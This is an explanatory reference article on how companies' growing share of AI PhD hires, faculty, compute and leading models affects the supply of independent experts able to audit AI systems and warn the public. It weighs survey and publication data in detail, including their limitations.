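# The growing share of AI researchers, computing power and publications held by companies, and what it means for independent warnings

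## What the studies count and why independence matters

Until the early 2000s, companies and universities shared AI research fairly evenly. Companies now hire most people who finish an AI doctorate in the United States and Canada, own most of the computing power needed for AI development, and release nearly all of the leading models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT. Universities still write most AI research papers.

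Researchers have mostly treated companies' growing share of AI research as a science policy problem, concerning who chooses the topics and who trains the next generation. It also matters for public safety. If most of the people who understand advanced AI work for the companies building it, it may be hard to find someone who can credibly warn the public when something is wrong. Employees know the systems best, but their salaries and often their shares depend on the company's fortunes. This gives listeners a reason to discount their reassurances, and sometimes their warnings too, since these can look like advertising for a powerful product. A professor with no such ties is easier to believe but may never have seen the system in question.

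### The case that companies dominate

The standard reference is a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a short summary of the article from MIT IDE, where Ahmed and Thompson worked, reports that companies lead in the three ingredients of modern AI research (data, computing power and skilled people) and that this lead now shows in research output.

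Data, computing power and talent reinforce one another. Companies collect data as a by-product of doing business. WhatsApp's users, for example, sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, a follow-up from the same MIT project. Companies can also pay for computers on a scale governments have not matched. Good data and big computers help them recruit researchers, as do the salaries they offer.

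The study measured output by papers at the leading AI conferences, the largest models of each year, and results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. By the early 2020s companies built almost all of the largest models and held most of the top benchmark results, but they contributed to only a minority of the papers. One weakness is that the study used the number of parameters in a model (the internal values that training adjusts) both to estimate computing power, an input, and to identify the largest models, an output. The findings on computing power and on the largest models are therefore less separate than the division into inputs and outputs suggests.

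Companies do most of the development work in many fields, but the researchers use a comparison with medicines to explain why this is more worrying in AI. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, an article from MIT's business school, reports Thompson's explanation that universities can afford to look for new drug targets, companies pay for the clinical trials, and the roughly even split has not held research back. AI research does not divide this way. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, was basic science, and companies put it into products almost at once. Whoever leads in applied work therefore also steers the basic research, so universities have no separate area of research to fall back on.

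The rest of the argument is that companies choose profitable topics, which often but not always serve the public interest. If every leading model comes from a company, there is no public-minded alternative to compare it with. Outside auditing could fill part of the gap. The paper cites one success from 2018, when Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented gender and racial bias in commercial face-recognition systems. But auditors need access to the systems or the means to build something comparable. Thompson told Eastwood that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is "to create a different model to compare it to", and that takes resources.

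The article calls for enough capability outside the companies to audit or monitor company models, or to build alternatives. That is more modest than its reputation suggests. It does not call for universities to do half of AI research, or any other fixed share. Thompson, a co-author, even said that industry's lead "isn't something to vilify", since it brings cheaper and better products. A rising industry share does not by itself show that outside capability has fallen below the level the article calls for, because in a growing field universities could lose share every year and still gain auditors.

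Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) are gloomier. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, they expect universities to play a smaller part in evaluating and criticising large models, because so few can train one. Thompson is also a co-author of this paper, so it extends the original argument more than it checks it. Their data also suggest a way round the problem. After Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Those researchers did not have to train a large model from scratch, but they did need Google to release one.

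Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025) go further in *Irresponsible AI*, arguing that the large technology companies' drive for scale conflicts with responsible AI. They suggest that researchers refuse company funding and that company staff form unions. However, their review relies on the 2023 article for the movement of new doctorates into companies, and that article's figures stop in 2020. Some trends have since reversed. The 2023 article, published in *Science*, reported that companies' presence at the leading conferences was rising, but *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has declined from a peak between 2018 and 2021.

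### Where the numbers come from

Much of the evidence traces back to a few sources, and each has its own blind spots.

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* is the latest round of a yearly questionnaire to computing departments in the United States and Canada. The survey is the usual source for where new doctoral graduates go to work. In 2025, 141 of the 226 invited departments and schools answered. The response rate rose from 50% the year before to 62% because the association had shortened its invitation list, while the number of replies fell from 157 to 141. Larger, research-heavy departments may reply more consistently, so a change in who answers can look like a change in the field. The association now draws most of its trend lines only from departments that answered every year from 2020 to 2025.

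OpenAlex is a catalogue of research papers, their authors and the institutions those authors list. Anyone can use it to count papers by country or type of employer. It covers papers worldwide, but much of the information about employers is missing.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a list of AI models going back to the field's beginnings and marks some of them as "notable". According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies in any of several ways:

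- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is more
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on some task of real interest
- historical importance, or a judgement by Epoch's staff that it matters as much as the others

Epoch AI's *AI Models* gives the citation threshold as 1,000, which is inconsistent with another of the organisation's pages. A separate label, "frontier", covers models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

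Companies account for 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and part of that lead comes from the criteria Epoch uses to compile the list. Universities seldom spend millions on a single model or serve a million users a month. Any model can qualify through citations, but these take years to build up, so they do little for a university model released a few months ago. The effect on the industry share is probably modest, since a university can still qualify by beating every other model on a benchmark.

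Most people encounter these numbers in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). For the subjects here, it draws on the Taulbee Survey, OpenAlex and Epoch. A newspaper that credits Stanford with the industry share of notable models is therefore reporting Epoch's count, and agreement between the Stanford and Epoch figures is not independent confirmation. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a steering committee of academic and industry experts.

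### Employers, stocks and flows

All of these counts depend on sector affiliation, the type of organisation that employs a person or that an author names on a paper. Researchers have to sort millions of inconsistently written affiliations into these types. According to a table in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used string matching on 115,234 papers. Their method used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. "Microsoft Reserch" is one change away from "Microsoft Research", so a program can treat them as the same organisation.

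OpenAlex uses its own trained model to match affiliations to institutions. OpenAlex's *Institutions and Raw Affiliation String Parsing* describes a test in which the model found about 92% of the true affiliations, and about 93% of the ones it assigned were correct. The developers have not updated the model since April 2023, so OpenAlex relies on back-up matching rules to identify any AI company founded later. It then gives each institution exactly one type. OpenAlex's *Institution types* lists Germany's Max Planck Society as a nonprofit and France's CNRS as a government agency. Most people would call the scientists at both academics, so "academia" is narrower in these statistics than in ordinary speech.

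Affiliation also doesn't show who funds a researcher, so a university post is weak evidence of independence. Professors count as academics even if they run their laboratories on company grants or take consulting fees. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies are a major funder of research on their own products and also control the data that such research needs. The Brookings article discloses that the MIT project behind the argument about industry dominance has received grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, as well as public and philanthropic money. These grants are not evidence of bias, and the project's findings are hardly favorable to the donors.

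Some figures measure a flow, the number of people who enter or leave a sector in a year, while others measure a stock, the number who work there at one time. Stanford HAI reprints an example of each from the Taulbee data. In 2024, 442 new AI doctorates took jobs in industry, academia or government. In 2024–25, computing departments had 6,683 faculty members across all specialities, not only AI. If companies hired every new AI doctorate for a year, the existing professors would still be there. Universities could also attract plenty of graduates and still shrink because senior people left faster.

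The number of experts who could warn the public is a stock, a total at a given time, but the best data measure flows over a period. Stanford HAI reports roughly such a total, 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, but doesn't break it down by employer.

Finally, any percentage depends on the total used. Stanford's report gives industry's share of new AI doctorates in 2024 as 65% in the text and 62.75% in a chart, and both are right. Industry hired 288 people, which is 65% of the 442 who took jobs in the three sectors. The chart's percentages imply a total of about 459, because they also count graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

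The gap is much wider for papers. Companies accounted for 11.5% of the 2024 AI papers whose authors' affiliations are known. OpenAlex could not identify a country for 39.3% of that year's AI papers. If the type of employer was missing about as often, the share of all AI papers traceable to a company was nearer 7%. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson counted only papers at leading conferences, included every paper with at least one company co-author, and found a share of 38% for 2020. Stanford puts papers that companies write with universities in a separate category, so it credits industry with six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, even though Google alone had authors on seven.

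### Four conditions for a credible warning

None of these statistics measures the ability to warn anyone. For that, this reference uses a working test of its own, which is not an established standard. An independent expert, for this purpose, is someone who understands advanced AI and whose income and access do not depend on a company that builds it. A community of such people could warn the public if it met four conditions:

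- **Knowledge.** Enough of its members understand how current systems work, including the large ones that few universities could build.
- **Access to the systems.** They can examine the models that matter, in enough depth to find a problem the company has missed or kept quiet.
- **Freedom to speak.** They can publish what they find without losing a job, a grant, shares or the access itself.
- **Enough organisation to be heard.** They have some body or meeting place through which a finding becomes a public warning, as the atomic scientists had after 1945.

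Counts of doctorates and papers relate mostly to knowledge, while figures on computing power and company disclosure relate to access. The data sources barely cover freedom to speak, although it is the condition company employees are most likely to lack. On organisation, the field's existing institutions are not clearly independent. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted 7 of the 12 NeurIPS board members in 2025 as affiliated with corporate organisations.

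Meeting one of these conditions can also make another harder to meet. The quickest way to learn how the most advanced systems work is to take a job at a company that builds them, and the job usually comes with shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading companies, faces this problem because many of the experts hold equity in the companies they would have to assess. Excluding them could leave too few qualified auditors, but including them without safeguards creates a conflict of interest. The proposal borrows remedies from established assurance regimes, including public registers of interests and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. Access can also limit independence, because a company that opens its systems to outsiders can set conditions on what they publish.

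Nobody has worked out how many independent experts would be enough. The number probably depends mostly on access. Two researchers were enough to expose the bias in face recognition products that companies were already selling. But even a large number of independent experts could miss a fault in a model that a company keeps to itself.

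## Where new AI doctorates take their first jobs

MIT researchers who argued that industry dominates AI research found that 21% of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities joined companies in 2004, and almost 70% in 2020. Their 2020 figure matches the Taulbee Survey's count of 153 graduates out of 219, so later rounds of the survey can extend the series. In those rounds, the share peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% by 2024.

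Companies hired as many people as before, so this does not mean they pulled back. The table uses counts from Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index for graduates who took jobs in the United States or Canada. The last column is calculated from those counts.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 66% |
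| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63% |
| 2017 | 116 | 60 | 2 | 65% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Companies hired 280 new AI doctorates in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while university hires rose from 79 to 145. Total hires grew by 80, with universities accounting for 66, companies for eight and government for six. The number going to companies therefore stayed nearly flat, but their share fell by 12 percentage points. Stanford HAI's own summary wrongly describes the share as flat.

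### One group of graduates, two percentages

Stanford's two figures for industry's share in 2024, 65% and 62.75%, use different totals. The first covers only graduates who took jobs in the three sectors. The second also includes 17 people reported in *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025): eight self-employed, five unemployed and four listed as "other".

Either total is fine as long as both years use the same one. The 77% share for 2022 uses the three-sector total. On the wider total, Stanford HAI put the 2022 share at 70.7%. Comparing 77% in 2022 with 62.75% in 2024 mixes the two totals and gives a fall of more than 14 points. The real fall was 12 points on the three-sector total, or eight on the wider one.

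### Fifteen years of first jobs

From 2010 to 2024, companies hired 2,263 new AI doctorates, universities 1,051 and government 77. Over that period, the number hired each year nearly quadrupled at companies and doubled at universities.

Hiring by universities did not clearly rise above its 2010 level until 2021, though. Universities hired 72 new AI doctorates in 2010 and exceeded that number only once in the next ten years, with 73 in 2018. Complaints in the 2010s that universities were losing out had a solid basis, since the field was growing and almost none of the growth reached them.

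Industry's share also rose less steadily than the percentages suggest. Most of the increase since 2010 happened in the first two years. The share then dropped to 56% in 2013, climbed unevenly to 72% by 2019 and jumped to 77% in 2022. In 2024 it was about the same as in 2012. There were only 130 to 250 graduates a year for most of the decade, so a couple of dozen people choosing differently could move the share by ten points or more.

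The pandemic may partly explain the peak. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a report by an expert committee in the United States, many universities froze hiring in 2020–21 while technology companies expanded quickly. Some people who would have become academics probably joined companies instead. The committee thought it hard to draw strong conclusions from the employment data for 2021 to 2023, a period that includes the year of the 77% figure. Some of the later fall may just be a return to normal.

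### The rebound in 2025

The Computing Research Association tracked doctorates awarded by a fixed group of departments in the United States. Companies hired 63.1% of the 2022 graduates whose outcomes are known, 60.0% of the next year's and only 54.8% of those from 2024, but their share recovered to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025.

These figures cover all of computing, from databases to computing education, not just AI. AI graduates are more likely to join companies, which in 2024 hired 63% of them and about 53% of the other graduates surveyed, measured on the wider total. But the two groups moved in the same direction between 2022 and 2024, so a rebound in AI is a reasonable guess. If AI gained as many points as computing as a whole, its industry share would be back at around 70%, though this is an extrapolation rather than a finding.

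As with the earlier fall, shares and numbers changed by different amounts. The departments in the Computing Research Association's fixed group awarded 16% more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024. If the number of graduates with known jobs grew at the same rate, companies hired about 30% more of them and universities about 4% fewer. Universities would then have stayed close to their higher 2024 intake while companies hired the additional graduates, much as universities had done two years before.

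Stanford HAI has changed its view of this trend. Writing about the 2022 graduates, it described an "intensifying brain drain" from universities into industry. In the 2026 edition, with data up to 2024, it wrote that the increase in academic jobs challenged the idea of a brain drain. The trend then reversed again for computing as a whole. Both judgements seem to rest too heavily on a year or two of data, and the second now looks at least premature.

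The meaning of "brain drain" is also unclear here. It could mean that universities end up with fewer experts than they had, but first-job data alone can't show whether that has happened, because professors leave for companies too. It could also mean that most new graduates join companies, in which case AI resembles engineering, and a high industry share isn't unusual in itself. The National Academies put the usual share of doctorates going to industry in engineering and the physical sciences at roughly 75%, and computing was at 71% on the same federal data in 2023.

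### What counts as an academic job

Of the 145 academic jobs in 2024, Siek and Batten list 62 as postdocs, which are temporary research posts, and only 38 as tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship. Another 21 people became researchers, 15 took teaching posts, and nine went to other computing departments. A postdoc may be looking for work again in two or three years, and companies are among the obvious employers. Excluding academic postdocs raises industry's share of the 2024 graduates from 65% to 76%.

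Federal data are good evidence that some of the growth in academic jobs was in lasting careers rather than postdocs, though they cover computing in general, not just AI. The US government's science statistics office, NCSES, surveys the graduates themselves and counts postdocs separately from other jobs. Its 2024 figures, in *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*, can be compared with the 2023 figures that the National Academies reprint. Among graduates with a definite job other than a postdoc, academia's share rose from 22.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, while industry's fell from 69.5% to 63.0%. The percentages imply that about 237 people had tenure-track posts lined up in 2024, against about 175 the year before. Postdocs grew as well, from 16.0% to 19.6% of all the graduates who reported their plans.

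"Industry" is just as broad a category. Of the 288 AI graduates whom companies hired in 2024, 213 went into research, 59 into other work and two into company postdocs, and the type of job is unknown for the remaining 14. The survey tables do not name the employers, which could include leading AI developers, banks, hospitals' software suppliers or small start-ups. Someone who studies AI at a firm that neither builds advanced models nor depends on a company that does could still qualify as an independent expert, so it would be a mistake to count all 288 as lost to outside scrutiny.

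Very few graduates go anywhere else. Government hired nine new AI doctorates in 2024, the most since at least 2010. The Taulbee table has no separate line for nonprofit organisations, which include some of the groups that test AI models. In the federal data for computing, published by NCSES, nonprofits accounted for 3.1% of definite jobs in 2024, or about 40 people.

### Graduates the surveys miss

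Departments often don't know where their graduates went. The Computing Research Association has no employment type for 578 of the 2,093 computing doctorates that US departments reported for 2025, or more than a quarter. Companies hired 935 of the other 1,515, or 61.7%. The share would be 72% if all the graduates with unknown jobs had joined companies, and 45% if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but a change in which graduates' jobs are unknown could account for part of a rise as small as six or seven points.

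The 2024 figures may undercount the new AI doctorates with no known job. Siek and Batten could not determine where 48 of the 545 AI graduates, or 9%, went to work. The survey also has a separate group, by coincidence also of 545 people, whose speciality the departments did not report, and most of them have no known job either. AI accounted for 30% of the graduates with a known speciality. If the share is similar in this group, it may include about 160 more AI doctorates.

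The AI series up to 2024 pools whichever departments replied each year, and the number of replies fell from 182 in 2022 to 157 in 2024. The rise in academic hiring therefore can't be the result of more departments replying, but it could come partly from a different mix of departments. The increase was only 66 jobs, and a handful of large departments could account for most of them.

The fixed group of departments that the Computing Research Association used for its 2025 trend lines avoids this problem, but it is smaller and somewhat more research-heavy, with 63 departments for doctorates. The choice of sample seems to have made little difference to the main result, which for 2025 is 61.4% in the fixed group and 61.7% among all US respondents.

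The survey lists robotics and computer vision, which many people would also call AI, separately from AI and machine learning. Counting them as AI adds 94 graduates for 2024 but leaves industry's three-sector share unchanged at 66%.

All the counts are too low because many departments do not reply. Taulbee respondents reported 2,173 doctorates for 2022–23, including those in Canada. The National Academies, using a broader definition of computing, counted more than 3,900 in the United States in 2023. The surveys also leave out anyone who never finishes, including students who leave academia for company jobs. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reports that a star student at the University of Chicago dropped out of the doctoral programme to take a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

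The surveys' biggest limitation is that they record only a graduate's first job. Someone who does a two-year postdoc and then joins OpenAI is still counted as an academic, and someone who spends three years at Google and then returns to a university is still counted as industry. Counting independent experts would require following people through their careers, which the Taulbee Survey isn't designed to do.

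### Moves between countries

Most people who earn computing doctorates in the United States come from abroad, and most of them stay at first. The National Academies found that students on temporary visas earned 58% of US computing doctorates in 2022, up from 51% ten years earlier. More than half of the international students came from China or India. According to the Computing Research Association, 93% of the 2025 graduates whose first location is known took a job in the United States. Of these 1,472 graduates, 23 went to China, 20 to the European Union, 12 to Canada and four to India. The locations of another 621 graduates are unknown, and departments may find it harder to trace those who went home.

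AI looks much the same. In Siek and Batten's data for 2024, 463 of the AI graduates were in the United States or Canada and 24 were elsewhere, with 58 unaccounted for. Those who left were, if anything, more likely to take university jobs than those who stayed, with 13 of the 24 doing so and nine joining companies.

Canada keeps a smaller share of its graduates. Of the 73 people with Canadian doctorates whose 2025 location is known, 36 stayed in Canada and 21 moved to the United States. These numbers are small and leave out almost half of that year's graduates.

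Visas affect which sector graduates work in as well as which country. The National Academies note that foreign graduates face quotas and delays in getting work visas for industry, which large companies can handle more easily than start-ups, and that they cannot take government jobs that require US citizenship. The citizenship requirement leaves fewer candidates for public agencies that want their own AI experts. Visas may also affect who feels free to speak, since graduates whose right to stay in the country depends on an employer have more to lose from a dispute with it.

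Stanford HAI expects fewer foreign graduates because the US government has revoked student visas and discouraged international enrolment. International applications for doctoral programmes still rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025 in the Computing Research Association's fixed group of departments. But the number of students starting in computer science fell 15% between 2024 and 2025. Since a doctorate takes a median of seven years from the start of graduate school, that drop will not affect the job figures until around 2030.

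There is no equivalent series for the rest of the world. Stanford HAI's international data on graduates come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and omit China, India and much of Africa. They also cover degrees, not jobs. This evidence doesn't show whether Chinese or European universities keep more of their new AI researchers than American ones do.

### Pay and preferences

Higher pay is the usual explanation for why graduates choose companies. According to the National Academies, new computing doctorates who went into industry in 2023 had a median salary of $170,000, against $130,000 in government and $110,000 in academia. The academic figure covers nine months and would be about $147,000 for a full year, though not every academic has a grant to pay for the summer. Bonuses widen the gap. At one leading public university, the 2022 graduates had an average starting salary of $167,231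 and signing bonuses averaging almost $50,000, while the department's assistant professors earned $142,443 for nine months.

In 2024, the median starting salary for new computing doctorates was about 55% higher in industry than in academia. This gap is large but not unusual. Biologists with new doctorates had a median starting salary of $120,000 in industry and $71,000 in academia, a difference of nearly 70%, according to NCSES's *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*.

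The job market is different for top AI specialists. Larry Birnbaum, a computer science professor at Northwestern University, told Sternlicht that corporate research jobs can pay as much as five times a professor's salary. When he was trying to recruit a promising researcher whom Google also wanted, Google arranged for the candidate to meet its co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The professors in the article disagreed about whether such offers are draining universities. Some saw academia as a healthy part of a booming job market, and hiring at Johns Hopkins University gives their view some support. It was planning to hire more than 100 tenure-track faculty for a new data science and AI institute. By comparison, only 38 new AI doctorates in the 2024 Taulbee data took tenure-track jobs in North American departments that grant doctorates.

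Headline offers are a poor guide to what most graduates earn. The National Academies treat salaries of $500,000 or more as outliers. For computer science doctorates in general, pay may even be falling. *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) reports a National Association of Colleges and Employers survey that projects an average of $121,667, down 4.2% after a 9.2% fall the year before. That average covers far more than AI, so a few specialists could receive extraordinary offers while the typical graduate earns less than before.

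It is also unclear whether pay limits the number of new academics. The National Academies concluded that the supply of doctorates was largely keeping pace with demand for research faculty at leading universities. The shortages were at teaching-focused universities and in government and national security work. Academics did report more trouble hiring in AI than in other subjects. But if leading departments can mostly fill the research posts they have, creating more posts would add more outside experts than trying to match company salaries, which universities could not afford.

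Graduates still seem open to academic careers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 254 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at top US universities. In the survey, 75% said they would consider a future job in academia, 68% at a large company and 31% in government. Between 64% and 70% rated each of four things as extremely important in a job: room to grow, professional culture, technical challenge and ownership of their research. They thought government was worse than both universities and companies on all four. International graduates more often mentioned salary and immigration, while US citizens more often mentioned doing some good for society. The survey is some years old, and pay has changed since.

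Studies that the National Academies cite found that doctoral students who prefer academic careers care most about autonomy and fundamental research, while those who prefer industry put more weight on pay and less on autonomy. The people who stay in universities may therefore be, on average, those who care most about choosing what they work on, a useful trait in someone who might have to give an unwelcome warning. But this research dates from 2010, and their committee could not tell how much the rise in industry salaries has changed what students want.

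## Professors who join companies or take their money

A professor can leave for a company, work for a university and a company at the same time (a dual affiliation), or stay at the university and accept company money for research. Only those who leave drop out of the count of academics. The count still includes professors with dual affiliations, although they are not independent experts in the sense used here. A research grant is usually a looser tie than a salary, but grants reach many more people.

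### How many professors leave

The 2023 *Science* article on industry's dominance reports that companies' hiring of AI research faculty has risen eightfold since 2006. The figure comes from an index that gives each year's hiring as a multiple of the 2006 level, so it doesn't show how many professors left.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) counted 211 AI professors at North American universities who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018, with one in 2004 and 40 in each of the last two years. An eightfold rise to 40 starts from only five people, and measured from 2004 the rise would be fortyfold. The *Science* article also compares its index with the total number of computer science research faculty, which grew far more slowly, but this sets the number leaving each year against the number employed. Departures can easily grow from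 a handful a year to 40, whereas universities could hardly employ eight times as many professors after a decade.

To find the departures, Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors and for 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or served on committees for three leading AI conferences. They narrowed the results to 4,086 profiles and checked each for a company job. A test at four universities suggested that the search had found about 71% of AI professors, so the true number of departures is probably higher than their count.

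The 84 universities in the main sample had an average of seven AI professors each, or about 590 in total. Forty departures in a year would be roughly 7% of them. The estimate is crude because the number of professors was growing and the search missed some who left. Losing that share in one year would be serious, though universities were also hiring.

The professors who left were increasingly prominent. At universities that lost someone, they accounted for about 5% of all citations to AI faculty between 2005 and 2011, and for almost 19% in 2018. Of the 211 who left, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12, while 62 founded start-ups. Carnegie Mellon University lost 16 tenured professors.

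The latest survey figures look much less alarming. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, part of the 2025 Taulbee Survey, reports that 109 North American departments lost 267 faculty members. Of these, 105 (39%) retired, 101 (38%) took academic jobs elsewhere, and only 20 (7.5%) took non-academic jobs. Another 11 went part-time, and the rest died or left for other or unknown reasons. The departments that answered the survey employed more than 5,500 people, including postdocs, so roughly one in 280 left for a job outside academia.

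Computing departments also hired 55 people from industry that year, more than they lost to it. But most of the new hires took teaching jobs or other posts outside the tenure track, and would not replace a departing research professor.

These figures cover all computing faculty, and AI professors may well leave at a higher rate. The survey doesn't separate companies from other non-academic employers, although the association describes the 20 as departures to industry. But a department might not report a professor on leave at a company as a loss, and it might count a professor who retires and then joins Google as a retirement.

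The two sources conflict less than they appear to. About two-thirds of the professors in Gofman and Jin's count left their universities completely, which would be about 27 of the 40 in 2018. Roughly half the departments invited to the 2025 survey answered its question about faculty losses, so doubling the 20 departures they reported gives about 40 for all of computing. The growth of the 2010s doesn't seem to have continued at the same pace, though the methods differ too much to be sure.

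Universities may lose more to companies through candidates who never join than through professors who leave. In departments that answered the survey every year, the number of tenured and tenure-track professors grew 12% between 2020 and 2025, but in the final year it fell at every rank. Departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they advertised. The usual reason a post stayed empty was that candidates had turned it down, which departments reported more than twice as often as a lack of suitable people. The survey doesn't show how many of those candidates chose a company over another university.

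### The departures of 2026

The 2025 survey predates a wave of departures that professors reported in 2026. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, 张 writes that Joey Gonzalez of the University of California, Berkeley thought faculty departures had risen sharply that year. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, worried that such moves would weaken open AI models in the West, because the companies hiring these professors mostly build closed ones.

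Companies now hire professors from other fields as well as computer science. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, all within about three months. The companies want them to produce research for decision-makers in government and business. Minutes after winning his field's most prestigious award, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. The economists' moves are a more direct loss for independent advice than his, because a government worried about unemployment would naturally have asked them for an outside opinion.

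*AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, repeats The Atlantic's rough tally of more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. This is small beside the thousands of computing professors in North America, but it is a large group if most of them work on the most advanced models. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), academics who stayed out of the companies warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. Their concern is about particular kinds of knowledge, which a count of professors doesn't measure well.

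### Who moves, and why

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by matching paper authors to US Census Bureau employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. This is one of the few estimates of where existing researchers work, rather than where new graduates go.

In this study, "industry" includes every employer that isn't a university or similar institution, so a nonprofit that tests AI models would count. Anyone who publishes mostly on AI counts as a researcher from their first paper, including doctoral students on a university payroll, so many of those who "leave academia" in these data have probably just finished their degrees.

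That may explain much of the age pattern. According to 爱范儿, the study found that researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older ones. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, cites a statistical model based on nearly seven million papers. It found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extreme groups, and without the underlying probabilities it doesn't show how many people moved. If a career is counted from the first paper, five years is about when a doctoral student would be looking for a job.

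The pay gap between industry and academia has widened most among top earners. Akcigit and colleagues report that between 2001 and 2021, annual earnings for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while those for the top academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Average academic pay fell after inflation. Moves to companies sped up around 2017, mainly because more young researchers joined large, long-established firms.

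Some professors join companies for research resources as well as money. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that she thought safety research on the most advanced models required, according to 爱范儿. But researchers also seem to value the freedom to publish. Schneier on Security cites evidence that companies can fill research jobs at salaries about 20% lower if they allow publication.

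Companies also hire people who have just had a visible success. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied 150,000 computer science researchers and compared those whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. Luck plays some part in which of two similar papers is accepted, so this is fairly good evidence that the publication itself attracts the offer.

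### Whether moving changes the research

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues compared researchers who moved into industry with similar researchers who stayed in universities. Those who moved tended to have more influential work already, and to work on deep learning, the neural network methods behind most modern AI. Their citations rose after the move, then slowly declined over about ten years. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki, Hain and two new co-authors used OpenAlex data and found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that their research then tended to become less novel and less influential.

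The number of papers falls much more clearly. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved permanently to industry with similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. This comparison is useful because any new job can disrupt someone's work. Those who joined industry published 65% fewer papers a year, and their chance of publishing anything in a year fell by 30 percentage points. They also obtained 530% more patents, but this is another large percentage from a small base, as their chance of patenting in a given year rose by only six percentage points. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms result in about 1,000 fewer public AI papers a year, plus 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science.

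It is harder to tell whether the move causes the decline in novelty and influence, because a matched comparison can only account for differences that appear in the data. Two researchers may have similar records, but the one who has lost interest in academic publishing may be more likely to take the company job.

The timing of job offers could also make the later decline look worse than it was. If researchers join a company soon after their best paper, their next one would probably have been less impressive even if they had stayed. Comparing them with researchers who did stay solves this only if those researchers had also just had a success.

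Researchers who join companies and stop publishing disappear from studies based on papers. Measures of novelty and influence after the move therefore cover only researchers who still publish. Companies may also be more willing to release some kinds of work than others.

Moving to a company probably does reduce the number of papers a researcher publishes. The fall is large, it appears even when these researchers are compared with other people who changed jobs, and companies have an obvious reason to keep valuable results private. The evidence for an effect on novelty and influence is weaker. For public warnings, the fall in papers may matter more, because a researcher who moves to a company may learn more about advanced AI while outsiders can read less of what they learn.

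### What students lose

Departures also affect the people a professor would have taught. Gofman and Jin tested this by studying start-ups, because knowledge is harder to measure. Their data covered 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI companies. For each university and year, they compared the share of AI professors who had left with the number of graduates who became founders. Their model allowed for lasting differences between universities and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

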